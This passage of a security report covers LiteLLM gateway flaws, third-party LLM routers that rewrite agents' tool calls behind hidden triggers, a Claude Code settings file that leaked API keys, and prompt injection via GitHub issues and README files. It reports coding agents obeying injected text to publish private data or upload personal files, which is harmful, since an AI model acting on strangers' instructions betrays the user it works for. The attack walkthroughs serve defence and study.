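**Trusted publishing**, a form of workload identity federation, lets a project name in advance the build process that may publish its releases to PyPI. PyPI gives that process a short-lived token. If LiteLLM had used trusted publishing in March and deleted its old token, the malicious scanner would have had no permanent PyPI credential to steal. PyPI also attaches a statement of origin to packages published this way, which the attackers' direct uploads would have lacked. LiteLLM had adopted trusted publishing by April, but it did not help in October because the attacker controlled the trusted build process.

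**Isolated build machines.** If the scanner had run on a machine without the publishing token, it could not have stolen the token. This defence also failed in October, for a similar reason. Someone with the owner's rights can write a new build job that retrieves the secrets.

**Limits on outbound connections.** A gateway only needs to contact its model providers and a few internal services. If a firewall blocks everything else, malware on the gateway can still read the keys but cannot send them to the attacker's server. These limits suit a gateway much better than a developer's laptop, which has to reach the whole web. A build machine falls in between, since it must at least contact the code host and the package index, where an attacker may also have accounts. The firewall doesn't stop malware from spreading inside the company's network, as the March version tried to do through Kubernetes.

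None of these measures deals with the cause of the October attack, which LiteLLM could have prevented by revoking the master key in May. It could also have limited the damage by giving the agent platform its own GitHub account with permission only to propose changes. In November LiteLLM stopped signing releases with a stored key, so there is no longer a signing key to steal. But an attacker who controls the release process, as this one did, would still get a valid signature.

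Installing fewer packages also helps. On 11 May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python ones, including the official package from the model provider Mistral. LiteLLM was safe because it sends requests to Mistral directly and never installed that package.

A company that installed a malicious release has to assume that the attacker has every credential on the machine. After March, LiteLLM advised replacing them all and checking for leftover files. FutureSearch also recommends emptying the installer's cache, because a copy of the package may remain there and get installed again.

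### Flaws in a gateway that is already running

After the March attack, LiteLLM advised customers to stay on version 1.82.6 or earlier until it had verified a newer release. That was sensible in March, but a company that followed the advice and never upgraded would have been running a gateway with at least two serious flaws by September. Each publicly known flaw gets a CVE number as a standard identifier. The table lists three flaws that LiteLLM fixed in 2026.

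| Flaw | What an attacker needed | What it gave them | First fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-42208 | A network connection to the gateway | The contents of its database, and possibly the power to change them | 1.83.7 |
| CVE-2026-49468 | A network connection to the gateway | A way past the login | 1.84.0 |
| CVE-2026-84377 | Any valid login | The gateway's provider keys | 1.88.6 and 1.96.2 |

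Rapid7's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026) traces the first flaw to the code that checks whether a caller's key is valid. The gateway looks up the key with a database query, which is an instruction written as text. LiteLLM inserted the caller's key directly into that text, so an attacker could send a "key" containing further instructions for the database. The attacker didn't need a real key because the flaw was in the key check itself. LiteLLM has since adopted the safe method of passing the key to the database separately from the query, as data.

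The Host header names the site a web request is meant for, but the sender can set it to anything. In CVE-2026-49468, a false value could get a request past LiteLLM's login. LiteLLM fixed this in version 1.84.0 and added further protection in later updates, including 1.84.3 and 1.85.2. *PYSEC-2026-388* (2026), an entry in OSV, a public database of software flaws, recommends that operators who cannot upgrade at once either put a server in front of the gateway to reject unexpected Host values or limit who can connect.

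Keys can also leak from a gateway without an attacker. In March 2026 LiteLLM disclosed that some custom guardrails (filters an operator adds to check requests) could cause the gateway to log callers' API keys in plain text. Administrators could see the keys in the spending records, and anyone with access to a connected monitoring service could see them there. Upgrading stops new keys from reaching the logs, but the operator still has to replace any keys already logged.

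### CVE-2026-84377: sending the key to the wrong address

The gateway normally sends each request to the chosen provider's address with the company's key attached. LiteLLM also accepts settings in a request that change its destination. If a user changes the address, the gateway should leave the company's key out of the request, because the new server is not authorized to receive it.

According to OSV's *CVE-2026-84377* (2026), before the fix, any logged-in user could direct a LiteLLM request to their own server, and the gateway would sometimes send the company's provider credentials with it. The user could also make the gateway contact internal services that they could not reach themselves.

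LiteLLM had tried to prevent this by checking requests for sensitive settings, but the check missed some settings that could change the destination or select a stored credential. It also did not look everywhere a setting could appear. For example, if the check refused a new address only in the usual place, a user could put the address inside another field and the request would pass. The code that later sends the request would read that field and send the company's key to the new address.

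A list of forbidden settings is hard to keep complete, because developers must update it whenever they add a feature that affects routing and must anticipate every way of writing the same setting. With an allowlist, the gateway accepts only the settings that users need and refuses everything else, including anything the developers forgot. Just before attaching a key, the gateway can also compare the destination with the address stored alongside that key, a check that works however the user wrote the request.

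The flaw has a severity score of 6.5 out of 10, or "medium", partly because the attacker needs a login. *CVE-2026-84377* (2026), from the vulnerability tracker OffSeq, reports no evidence of exploitation as of 1 December 2026 and advises upgrading "when convenient". That advice seems too relaxed for a gateway. A company with two hundred developers has at least two hundred virtual keys that satisfy the login requirement. A thief with any one of them could have used this flaw to get the company's provider key, which the virtual key's budget does not limit.

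Version 1.88.6 fixes the flaw for releases up to 1.88.5, and version 1.96.2 fixes it for releases from 1.89.0 onwards. OffSeq also lists 1.89.7 and six other fixed versions, presumably one for each release line in between. Operators should check separately that their version fixes CVE-2026-59823, a similar flaw.

### Automated attacks on gateways

Attackers have tried to make gateways send out their keys. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* describes 2,704 requests to a function that administrators use to check a provider's settings. The function makes the gateway contact a server, and the attackers supplied the address of one they controlled. They logged in with a default administrator key, hoping the operator had never changed it.

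The requests came from many rented cloud addresses, but all were labelled as coming from the same desktop browser. Each address was active on a single day and typically sent exactly 159 requests, which Zenity Labs takes as a sign of one automated tool. At that rate, 2,704 requests would have come from about 17 addresses. An operator who blocked each address after noticing it would have been too late, because the attackers had already stopped using it.

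Another 16 requests were attempts to make the gateway fetch data from the cloud metadata service, an internal address where programs on a rented machine can get that machine's cloud credentials. Many of Google's LLMjacking cases began with a stolen credential of this kind.

On 13 November 2026 Amazon published a post about AI agents that had attacked decoy AI gateways, and the FBI issued an alert the same day. LiteLLM (2026) argues that agents also make it riskier to publish a fix, because attackers can use them to work out the flaw from the corrected code before most customers have upgraded. In October LiteLLM announced a private registry that will offer fixes for the most severe flaws before their public release. This will give customers with access more time to upgrade but leave everyone else running the flawed version for a little longer.

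### Hardening a gateway

Patching removes a flaw completely, but LiteLLM releases new versions so often that keeping up is demanding. Since 29 June 2026 the company has actively supported only the four most recent stable release lines, according to its *Release cadence changes and an LTS version pilot* (2026). It went from 1.100.0 in early September to 1.107.0 by 21 October, or about one new line a week. At that rate, a line may lose support after roughly a month. In November LiteLLM began a one-month trial of a line with longer support, which would suit companies that can't upgrade this often.

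The need for quick patches conflicts with the three-day wait that protects against malicious releases. PyPI's answer is to keep the wait for ordinary upgrades and skip it for security fixes. Dependabot and Renovate, which propose upgrades automatically, already do this by default. An operator can reduce the remaining risk by taking the smallest upgrade that contains the fix. For example, moving from 1.88.5 to 1.88.6 involves far fewer changes to review than moving to 1.96.2.

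Replacing the default administrator key takes a few minutes and would have blocked the requests that Zenity Labs recorded. It would not have stopped an employee, or a thief with an employee's virtual key, from exploiting CVE-2026-84377, and it does not stop an attacker who can bypass the login.

An operator can also make the gateway reachable only from the company's network. This keeps out attackers who scan the internet, even if the gateway has an unpatched flaw that they could exploit without logging in. But malware on an employee's laptop is already inside that network and can send the gateway the same requests as the employee.

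An allowlist of upstream addresses covers that case. The operator lists the providers' addresses and configures a firewall outside the gateway to block all other destinations, including the cloud metadata service. A user who exploited CVE-2026-84377 could still tell the gateway to send the key to their own server, but the connection would fail. The same rule would have stopped malware on the gateway from sending stolen keys to the address used in March. The entries have to be narrow, because if the list permits every address under a large cloud company's domain, an attacker may be able to rent a server there and receive the key.

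Giving each team its own gateway reduces the loss when other measures fail. If the research and customer-support teams each have a gateway with its own provider key, a thief who breaks into one doesn't get the other's key. This also means more gateways to patch, and separating them helps little against a malicious release if the company upgrades them all on the same day.

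## A third-party router that reads and changes traffic: the study of 428 services

The attackers who targeted LiteLLM had to break into a gateway to read its traffic, but the operator of a third-party router can already read the traffic that customers choose to send through it. A developer adds a router by changing one setting, the address where the assistant sends its model requests. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026) lists the usual reasons for using one: a single key for many providers, lower prices, a fallback when a model is unavailable, and access from regions that a provider does not serve.

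In *Your Agent Is Mine*, published in April 2026, Liu, Shou and colleagues tested 428 routers. Nine altered tool calls on their way to the customer. The researchers also sent planted Amazon credentials through the routers, and someone later used credentials sent through 17 of them. One router took the money from a planted cryptocurrency wallet.

### Copying secrets and rewriting tool calls

A router can copy secrets without changing any traffic. Suppose a developer asks an assistant why a program fails to start. The assistant opens the program's settings file, which contains an AWS key, and sends the contents to the model with its next request. The router forwards the request and the model answers it, but the router's operator keeps a copy of the key. The developer cannot notice this because the traffic is the same as it would be with an honest router.

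A router can also change the model's reply. If the reply contains a tool call to download an installer from the maker's website, the router can replace the address and leave the rest of the call unchanged. The assistant receives a correctly formed command and runs it with the developer's permissions. The command can read credentials that are stored on the developer's machine and never went through the router.

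Prompt injection works only if the model follows the injected instructions. A router changes the reply after the model has written it, so training the model to refuse harmful requests does not help against this attack. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, tested both attacks on the same agent tasks with five models. Prompt injection in the user's request redirected the agent in 42.6% of cases, and rewriting the reply redirected it in 89.1%.

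Liu's team describes a version of the attack that gets past defences that check web addresses. When a command installs a package, the router replaces the package's name with a similar one that the attacker has already registered. The command still downloads from the usual package index, so its address looks right. The malicious package may also stay in the installer's cache and affect later projects.

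The researchers built a router that carried out these attacks to test whether assistants would accept altered replies. They sent 1,000 requests per attack through each of four agent programs: Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and OpenClaw. None of the four checked whether the model had produced the reply it received. Altered commands arrived in a valid form every time, and altered package names 99.6% of the time. A permission prompt or a sandbox (an environment that restricts what a program can reach) could still have stopped the command from doing harm.

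### Testing 428 routers

Liu's team bought access to 28 routers from sellers on Taobao and Xianyu, two Chinese marketplaces, and from online shops hosted by Shopify. They also collected 400 free routers from public communities. For each router, they registered an account and connected a coding agent in a sandbox. The agent worked through randomly selected tasks that required it to run commands, install packages and change files. The researchers ran every tool call the router returned and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and new processes. A separate AI agent then reviewed the suspicious cases.

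The researchers counted a router as malicious only if it replaced a command or package with one an attacker controlled. Harmless reformatting did not count. They counted a planted AWS credential only if somebody later used it.

| Behaviour | 28 paid routers | 400 free routers |
|---|---|---|
| Altered tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Hid the alteration behind a trigger | 0 | 2 |
| Led to use of a planted AWS credential | 0 | 17 |
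| Took money from a planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

The figures for credentials are probably too low, because the table would not include an operator who copied a credential but never tried it. The Stony Brook experiment with published keys suggested that thieves sometimes hold keys for weeks before using them. The loss from the wallet was under $50.

The study found no credential theft among the 28 paid routers, but this is weak evidence that paying makes a customer safer. If each paid router had the same chance of leading to theft as a free one, about 4%, a sample of 28 would still contain no case about three times in ten. One of the paid routers did alter tool calls.

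The sample covers the commodity market, where small vendors resell pooled access. Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities. Two open-source templates, sub2api and new-api, accounted for most of the free ones. The researchers did not test enterprise services or routers that require an invitation, so their results do not show how often a large commercial router misbehaves. OpenRouter, one of the largest, reports more than 10 million users, according to *VeriRouter* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

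### Hidden triggers and the limits of testing

Two of the nine routers that altered tool calls did so only under certain conditions. One started only after 50 requests. The other did so only when the agent was working on a Rust or Go project in "YOLO mode", in which it carries out tool calls without asking for approval. A trigger could also depend on the time of day, a word in the prompt or the tool the model calls.

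Triggers make it impossible to prove by testing that a router is safe. If a router altered one reply in 100 at random, a company that sent 300 test requests would have only about a 5% chance of seeing no altered replies, so finding none would be quite reassuring. But a router that attacks only Rust projects would pass any number of tests on Python projects. The company would have to guess the trigger condition to catch it. An operator can also start altering replies after the test.

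Longer and more realistic tests catch more routers, as Liu's team showed by finding these two. A company has good reason to leave a router that fails a test, but it should not trust a router with secrets just because the router passed.

### Leaked keys and badly protected relays

An honest operator can also expose its customers, because routers often buy access from other routers. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* repeats an example from the study in which a developer buys access on Taobao. The seller gets it from a larger reseller, which sends requests through OpenRouter to the company that runs the model. Everyone along the way can read and change the traffic, and the developer knows only the Taobao seller. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* notes that if one router in such a chain changes the traffic, the others cannot detect it.

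Liu's team ran two experiments to find out how traffic ends up with strangers. In one, they deliberately leaked an OpenAI key on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups where router operators meet. Other people used it to generate 100 million tokens with GPT-5.4. Because the researchers owned the account, they could see the content of more than seven coding sessions, at least one of which contained several credentials. They could not always tell whether a router operator or an unrelated person had used the key.

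The leaked key shows another risk of buying from sellers who use stolen keys. The seller can read the customer's code, and the key's rightful owner may be able to read it too. The owner has good reason to check the account's records when the bill arrives.

In the other experiment, the researchers set up decoy relays (small routers) with known flaws or weak passwords, using 20 web domains and 20 network addresses. The decoys received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses. Some of these were probably automated scans, but other people later began to send real customers' traffic through the decoys. About two billion tokens passed through them in 440 coding sessions across 398 projects or machines, and the researchers counted 99 different credentials in the traffic. They kept only summary data and scrambled fingerprints of the credentials.

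Whoever controlled the relay could have altered commands in all 440 sessions. In 401 of them (91%), the agent was running tool calls without asking for approval, so an attacker would not have needed a hidden trigger or a clever disguise.

SANS ISC's *The Coding-Agent Trap*, posted on 31 August 2026, describes a similar case. Somebody found a decoy that imitated a model service and included it in an offer of "free" access to language models. The decoy then received a real coding session with the conversation so far, file contents, folder names and a list of the tools on the developer's machine.

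### What altered replies do to coding agents

Liu's experiments showed that altered tool calls reach the agent, but not how often agents run them. Fu, Li and colleagues tested this with Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (July 2026). They wrote 400 harmful tool calls and inserted each one into recorded sessions of three real bug-fixing tasks, for a total of 1,200 attempts per agent and method. Some methods replaced the model's reply with the harmful call, and others added the call to the genuine reply. In the subtler versions, a model rewrote the explanation so that the harmful action seemed part of the task.

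The agents' own safeguards blocked none of the harmful calls, whichever method the researchers used. Fu's team first ran each agent in its most permissive mode, then tried several stricter modes with the same result. Claude Code's planning mode, for example, is supposed to prevent file changes, but it does this by instructing the model not to make them. A router that writes its own tool call does not have to follow that instruction. Some agents can ask a model to review a tool call before running it, but they send the review request through the same router, which can change the verdict.

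The study left out Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves actions, so it does not show that this approval fails. Approval helps only if the person reads each command, and a package name that differs from the intended one by a letter or two is easy to overlook.

Tests by Fu's team suggest that developers are unlikely to notice the attack from the results of their work. After an injection, the share of tasks completed fell by less than one percentage point with two of the four models and by about seven points with the other two. These differences are rough, because the team used only three tasks and ran each attempt once.

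Luo and colleagues found that passing tests can also be misleading. They had a router insert security weaknesses into code that a model had written for programming exercises. Of the altered solutions that passed the public tests, 99.7% contained the weakness, because the tests checked only whether the program worked. The router also used the customer's key to have the same model rewrite the explanation to match the altered code in style, which the customer would have paid for.

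### Gates, screening and logs

The simplest defence is to connect directly to the model provider, which leaves no router to read or change the traffic. A company that wants central billing and a choice of models can run its own gateway, but must then protect it against attacks like those on LiteLLM. Liu's team tested three defences that customers who still use a third-party router can run on their own machines.

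An allowlist gate checks each command before the agent runs it, and blocks downloads from domains and installations of packages that are not on its approved lists. Anomaly screening scores each tool call on features such as risky commands or unusually random-looking text, and flags high-scoring calls for review. The table shows how both performed on examples the researchers generated.

| Defence | Altered commands caught | Swapped packages caught | Alterations behind a trigger caught | False alarms |
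|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist gate | 100% | 100% | Not measured | 1.0% |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% | 50.0% | 50.9% | 6.7% |
| Anomaly screening, stricter threshold | 43.5% | Almost none | Not given | 1% |

The gate's perfect score applies to attackers who do not know about it. In a further test, the attackers put their malicious program on a domain the gate allowed, or placed a script on the machine beforehand and ran it with a harmless-looking command. The gate failed every time. Many companies have to allow a public code host, and attackers can upload files there too.

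The list of packages matters as much as the list of domains. One part of the study describes a gate that checks only domains. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* points out that this gate would miss a swapped package, because the package comes from an approved index. The gate that scored 100% checked both packages and domains.

Fu's team got much worse results from an allowlist, which blocked only 31% to 44% of the harmful calls, probably because their examples were more varied. Of the 400 examples, 123 wrote or edited a file instead of running a command, and a list of allowed domains and packages can't detect a bug inserted into a login check. Between 30% and 44% of the calls that the allowlist blocked were legitimate.

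The study also tested having a separate model review each call over a connection that bypassed the router. The reviewers blocked 39% to 64% of the harmful calls, depending on the model and the method of attack. A developer who can reach a provider directly for these reviews could often send the agent's own requests there too.

The gate also has to fail closed, so that an error blocks the command. In Claude Code, developers can build a gate as a hook, a program that runs before each tool call. If the hook crashes or takes too long, Claude Code continues with its normal permission process, and in a session without approvals the command runs. A mistyped path in the settings can also disable the hook without warning. METR's dashboard failed in the same way. Developers can check for the problem with a similar test, by asking the agent to run a harmless command that the gate should block.

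Anomaly screening catches 89% of plainly altered commands, but these are so rare that most of its alerts would be false alarms. Suppose a company's agents make a million tool calls and a router alters one in 1,000. The screening would flag 890 of the 1,000 altered calls, but also 6.7% of the 999,000 genuine ones, or about 66,900. Staff would have to look through about 75 false alarms for every real attack flagged. The stricter threshold reduces that number to about 23, but the screening then misses more than half of the altered calls.

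At the same rate, the gate would produce about ten false alarms for every real attack. Most would be easy to fix, because all the false alarms in the researchers' test came from legitimate download sites missing from the list.

A log doesn't prevent an attack, but it helps a company respond to one. Liu's team recorded each request and reply with the router's address and a hash of the original reply, which took about 1.26 kilobytes per entry. If a company later learns that a router was malicious, it can use the log to find which sessions went through that router and which credentials to replace. The company has to remove secrets from the entries before storing them, so that nobody can steal them from the log, and keep the log where the router's operator cannot reach it.

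None of these measures stops a router from copying secrets. The customer can only keep secrets out of the files and command output that the agent reads, and replace any credential that has passed through a router they no longer trust.

### Replies signed by the provider

All of these checks judge whether a tool call looks harmful, because the agent has no way to find out whether the model produced it. A digital signature would let the agent verify this. The provider would sign each reply with a private key that only it holds, and a program on the customer's machine would check the signature with the matching public key. If a router changed the reply, the check would fail and the agent would not run the command. Email already uses a similar method, DKIM, to show that a message came from the domain it names and that nobody altered the signed parts on the way.

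Luo and colleagues worked out the details in a system called sign-c. Honest routers often rearrange fields or change the spacing, which would break a signature on the whole reply. In sign-c, the provider's side therefore first reduces the reply to the parts that determine what the agent does, which are the tool calls, with their names and arguments, and the reason the model stopped. It then signs a hash of those parts along with a hash of the request, the session and the turn in the conversation. Including the turn stops a router from reusing an old signed reply.

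A dishonest router could remove the signature, and the agent might accept the unsigned reply. To prevent this, the customer's program must already have the provider's public key and the information that the provider signs its replies. It can get both directly from the provider's website, or they can come with the software. The router can then only deliver the genuine tool call or block it, and the customer would notice a blocked call.

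In tests on new-api, one of the router templates common in Liu's sample, sign-c rejected every altered reply and no genuine ones. It added 0.0167% to the response time, which is under 2 milliseconds on a ten-second reply. The researchers ran the signing component themselves, so the tests show that the method works with a real router but not that any provider is ready to use it. The signature does not cover the model's written explanation, so a router could still change that text. Agents that run code from it would need a signature that covers it too.

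Signing the replies does not protect secrets in the request, because the router reads the request before the provider signs the reply. Protecting them requires encryption that only the provider can undo. Luo's team included this as an option that encrypts the body of the message but leaves the model's name readable, so that the router can still direct the request. Providers would have to support both the encryption and the signatures.

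Some routers change requests for legitimate reasons, such as adding instructions or choosing a model according to private rules, so the customer cannot just require that requests arrive unchanged. Yao and colleagues combine a provider's signature with zero-knowledge proofs, which let the router prove that it followed its approved rules without revealing them. The signature takes about 4 milliseconds. Checking the rules for every turn adds about 4 seconds to a reply, or 0.11 seconds if the conversation stays with one model.

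No major model provider seems to offer signed replies yet. Liu's team found none in April 2026, and Luo's team reported the same in May. In *AIRP Provenance Seal and Register*, an individual's proposal for an internet standard from August, Flores (2026) complains that recipients cannot establish which model produced a reply. In October, Yao's team still had to assume that providers would sign replies. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user asked OpenAI and Anthropic for signed replies and encrypted prompts because of third-party relays.

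A smaller service, EigenAI, does sign every reply. According to EigenLabs' *Verify Signature*, the signature covers a network number, the model's name, the prompt and the output, joined without separators. Someone could therefore move words from the end of the prompt to the start of the output without invalidating the signature, so customers should check it using their own copy of the prompt.

### Sealing the router in hardware

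Xie and colleagues propose AEGIS, a router that protects both replies and secrets without help from the provider. It uses an enclave, a part of a computer that the processor isolates so that even the machine's owner cannot read or change what happens inside. The hardware can also issue an attestation, a signed statement containing a hash of the program in the enclave. A customer who knows the right hash can check remotely that the enclave is running the expected program.

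AEGIS puts only the part of the router that handles plain text into the enclave. Accounts, billing and the choice of provider account stay in the operator's ordinary software. The process works as follows:

1. The operator publishes the enclave program's source code and records a signed description of it in a public log.
2. The customer reviews the code, or has a coding agent do so, then builds the program and notes its hash.
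3. At the start of a session, a small program on the customer's machine sends the enclave a random number. The attestation has to contain that number, the expected hash and the certificate of the current connection. If anything is wrong, the customer's program sends no prompt.
4. The enclave asks the operator's software which provider and account to use. The operator can name a provider but cannot supply a network address, because the enclave takes the address from a list in its own code.
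5. The enclave sends the request to the provider unchanged and returns the reply unchanged. It gives the operator only figures such as the number of tokens, for billing.

The order of the third step matters because some earlier routers with enclaves let customers check the attestation after sending the prompt, when any secrets in it may already have leaked.

Xie's team tried all the attacks from Liu's study on an ordinary router, where they succeeded, and then on AEGIS, which blocked them. A recording of the traffic on the operator's machine contained only encrypted data. AEGIS also successfully handled all 100 test requests to each of OpenAI, Google's Gemini and OpenRouter. It added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, of which 3.7 came from ordinary forwarding and 2.0 from the enclave. The delay grew to 183 milliseconds for a four-megabyte request, such as one with large images.

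The protection depends on somebody reviewing the code properly, because an attestation proves which program is running, not that the program is safe. Xie's team kept the code that needs review down to 851 lines. They planted ten flaws in it and asked two coding agents to find them. Claude Code found all ten, Codex found eight, and neither raised a false alarm on the clean version. A malicious author would probably hide a flaw more carefully than the researchers did.

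AEGIS also assumes that the hardware is secure, although researchers have broken other enclaves by measuring side effects such as timing. The operator can still see the size and timing of each encrypted piece of a reply. Earlier research has shown that an observer can use these to work out the lengths of words or word fragments and reconstruct some of the text. Padding every piece to the same size would help, but the prototype does not do this.

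The enclave protects a request only at the router where it runs. If it forwards the request to an ordinary router, that router can read and change everything. OpenRouter, one of the services in the test, is itself a router. Xie's team suggests that an enclave could require an attestation from the next router too, but they have not built this. AEGIS also protects only the customer's secrets, not the operator's provider credentials, which remain in the operator's ordinary software.

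A dishonest operator could still send requests to an account or provider the customer doesn't expect, as long as it is on the approved list. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) proposes an enclave that also checks each choice of provider, model and price against terms the customer has set. This covers more kinds of cheating but puts more decisions into the code that customers have to review.

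A seller who makes money by copying credentials has no reason to install AEGIS. It is useful to honest operators, who can use it to prove they do not read their customers' traffic, and to companies willing to refuse any router without such proof. People who buy cheap access on Taobao are the least likely to insist on proof, because they may have no other way to reach the models.

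## Assistant tools with too much permission: Claude Code settings and the GitHub MCP server

In 2025, researchers at the security company Check Point found that an attacker could use a malicious project to redirect the model requests of anyone who opened it in Claude Code, and could collect their provider key. Unlike users of a third-party router, these developers would not have chosen where their requests went. A few months earlier, the security company Invariant Labs had shown that a stranger could get an assistant to publish a user's private GitHub data without stealing any credential. In both cases, the assistant used the developer's access to act on input from someone the developer had no reason to trust.

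### How a project could redirect Claude Code

Teams can keep Claude Code settings in a file inside a project, so that everyone who copies the project gets the same set-up. Anyone who can change the project's files can therefore change the settings. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) found that an attacker could use this file to set environment variables, including the one that holds the address for model requests. Companies can legitimately use this variable to point Claude Code at their own gateway.

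The researchers pointed it at a program on their own machine that recorded traffic, and then started Claude Code. In a new folder, Claude Code asks whether the user trusts the folder's contents. Several requests had already left before the researchers could answer. Each one carried their full API key in a header, and some appeared to include the names of the project's files and descriptions of recent changes. An attack would have gone as follows:

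1. The attacker publishes a project whose settings file contains the address of the attacker's server.
2. A developer copies the project and starts Claude Code in its folder.
3. Claude Code reads the settings file and adopts the address.
4. Claude Code sends its first requests, with the developer's key, to the attacker's server.
5. Claude Code asks whether the developer trusts the folder.

The attacker already had the key by the time the developer answered, so answering no did not protect it. The attack only required the developer to copy a project and start the assistant in it, which many developers do several times a week. It was not prompt injection, because it did not depend on the model misinterpreting anything.

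The attacker also had to get the settings file to a developer. Donenfeld and Vanunu suggest that an attacker could publish a useful-looking tool that contains the file, hide the file among genuine changes offered to an existing project, or use one compromised employee account to add it to a company's internal code. Reviewers tend to read settings files less carefully than program code.

Check Point reported the flaw on 28 October 2025, and Anthropic fixed it on 28 December. Claude Code now sends nothing over the network until the user agrees to trust the folder. The fix is in version 2.0.65. According to Debian's security tracker entry, *CVE-2026-21852*, users with automatic updates already have it. Anyone who updates by hand needs to install that version or a later one.

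The fix corrects the order of events but leaves the setting in place. Backslash Security, which sells protection for AI coding tools, points out that Claude Code doesn't show a second prompt about the destination. If a developer trusts a folder without reading its settings, a changed address can still take effect. LiteLLM's CVE-2026-84377 had a similar cause, because its software also attached a key to a request without checking that the key belonged at that address. Claude Code can't refuse every address except Anthropic's, because companies with gateways need to change the address. It could accept the address only from the user's own settings or the employer's, or show the new address and ask for approval.

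### What the stolen key could open

The Hacker News (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 5.3 out of 10, which seems low given what the key can access. An Anthropic API key belongs to a workspace, an area of the account where a team can also store files, and any key in the workspace can work with all of those files.

Anthropic does not let users download files they uploaded. Donenfeld and Vanunu got around this by asking Claude to make an identical copy with its code-execution tool. The service treated the copy as a file Claude had generated and let them download it. A thief with one developer's key could therefore read files that colleagues had uploaded with other keys. The thief could also delete files, plant new ones or use up the 100 GB of storage.

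A spending cap would limit the bill for stolen model calls but would not protect these files. A company can reduce the loss by giving each team its own workspace, so that one team's key does not open another team's files.

A secret scanner would not flag the malicious settings file, because the file contains the attacker's address but no secret. Encrypting the stored key or replacing it every month would not stop the attack either.

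Even before the fix, opening unfamiliar projects in a container that held no valuable credentials would have protected developers' keys. A thief outside the company's network could not have used a virtual key for a gateway that accepts connections only from that network. A credential broker that adds the key only to requests for approved addresses would also have kept it from the attacker.

### Private data in a public pull request

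Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack in which the credential was not stolen. The researchers set up a GitHub account with one public project (a simple Pac-Man game) and several private ones. They connected the account to Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application, through GitHub's MCP server and used Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model.

Anyone can open an issue on a public GitHub project. The researchers opened one that contained instructions for an AI system, then, acting as the account's owner, asked the assistant to look at the project's open issues. The assistant followed the instructions and copied information from the private projects into a pull request on the public one. A pull request is a proposed change to a project, and anyone can read it if the project is public. This one revealed the names of private projects and the owner's salary and plan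 to move to South America.

In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, a commentary on the demonstration, Willison attributes the danger to what he calls the "lethal trifecta": the assistant had access to private data, read text from strangers, and could send data out. GitHub's server provided all three through a single token, and removing any one of them would have stopped the leak.

Invariant Labs stresses that the server's code contained no flaw for GitHub to patch. Each request came from the owner's own assistant, carried a valid token and was for something the token allowed. GitHub had no way to detect that the pull request was a stranger's idea.

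### Why a narrower token works and a fresh one does not

In August 2025, GitHub added a secret scanner to its MCP server, free for tool calls that involve public projects (GitHub, 2025). It can stop an assistant from pasting a token into a public comment. But it would not have caught the leak in Invariant Labs' demonstration, because the pull request contained no token, and a salary or a moving plan has no format that a scanner could recognise.

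Rotating the token would not have stopped the attack, because the attacker never had it. The assistant would have used the new token in the same way.

If the owner gives the assistant a fine-grained token that covers only the Pac-Man project, the attack fails even if the assistant follows the instructions in the issue. GitHub's API rejects its request for a private project, so the assistant has nothing private to put in the pull request.

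Using a separate token for each project is less convenient. A developer with twenty projects has to create and renew many more tokens, and some tasks involve two projects, such as changing a private program to suit a new version of a public library. Invariant Labs also recommends limiting the assistant to the projects it needs, but considers token permissions rigid and suggests a rule that lets each session work with only one project. The company sells software that enforces such rules.

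The session rule is more convenient because the developer can use one token for a different project each day. However, it covers only the tool calls that pass through the software enforcing it. An assistant that can run commands may reach GitHub another way, such as through a login the developer saved on the machine for ordinary work. A single-project token has the same weakness if the assistant can reach a broader credential, so the developer has to check what other credentials are on the machine.

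Neither measure protects the public project itself, because injected text could still get the assistant to change the project's code if the token permits writing. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), a study of hidden text on GitHub aimed at AI systems, recommends giving agents that read issues no secrets and no write access beyond what they need. An agent that sorts issues, for example, has to read and label them but does not need to change code or approve pull requests. The study also advises keeping cloud credentials away from any automated job that an outsider can start by posting a comment.

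Filtering the text is less dependable. The same study recommends removing hidden text written by outsiders before the agent reads it, but warns against removing all hidden text, because projects use some of it for their own automation. An attacker can also put the instructions in visible text, as Invariant Labs did.

Mail is harder to protect in this way than code. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, quotes Microsoft's advice against granting full access to a mailbox where read-only access would do. A read-only scope stops the assistant from sending or deleting messages, but it cannot separate strangers' text from private data, because both are in the same inbox. The user of a mail assistant therefore has to remove the third part of Willison's combination by keeping tools that can send data elsewhere out of the session. Even a tool that opens web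 pages can send data, because the assistant can put private text into the address it requests.

### How often agents follow injected text

Invariant Labs' demonstration shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it succeeds. In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the success rate for attacks placed in installation instructions. They collected 500 real README files, which introduce a project and explain how to install it, and added instructions telling an agent to send a private file from the user's computer to an attacker.

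A commercially available agent that operates a computer followed instructions placed in a project file and uploaded a file of personal data in up to 85% of attempts, the highest rate among the variants tested. Success rates were similar for projects in five programming languages and for instructions at three positions within the file. Models from four families also tended to follow the instructions in a simulated environment. An agent that uploads personal data this way may well upload a file that contains keys.

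Kao's team also tested whether people would notice the text, and none of the 15 participants did. The group was small enough that some readers might still notice it. Even if 18% of readers would, all 15 people in a group that size would miss it about one time in twenty. Still, a company should not count on its developers to spot such text. The team also tried 12 detectors based on fixed rules and six based on language models, and none was reliable without raising too many false alarms.

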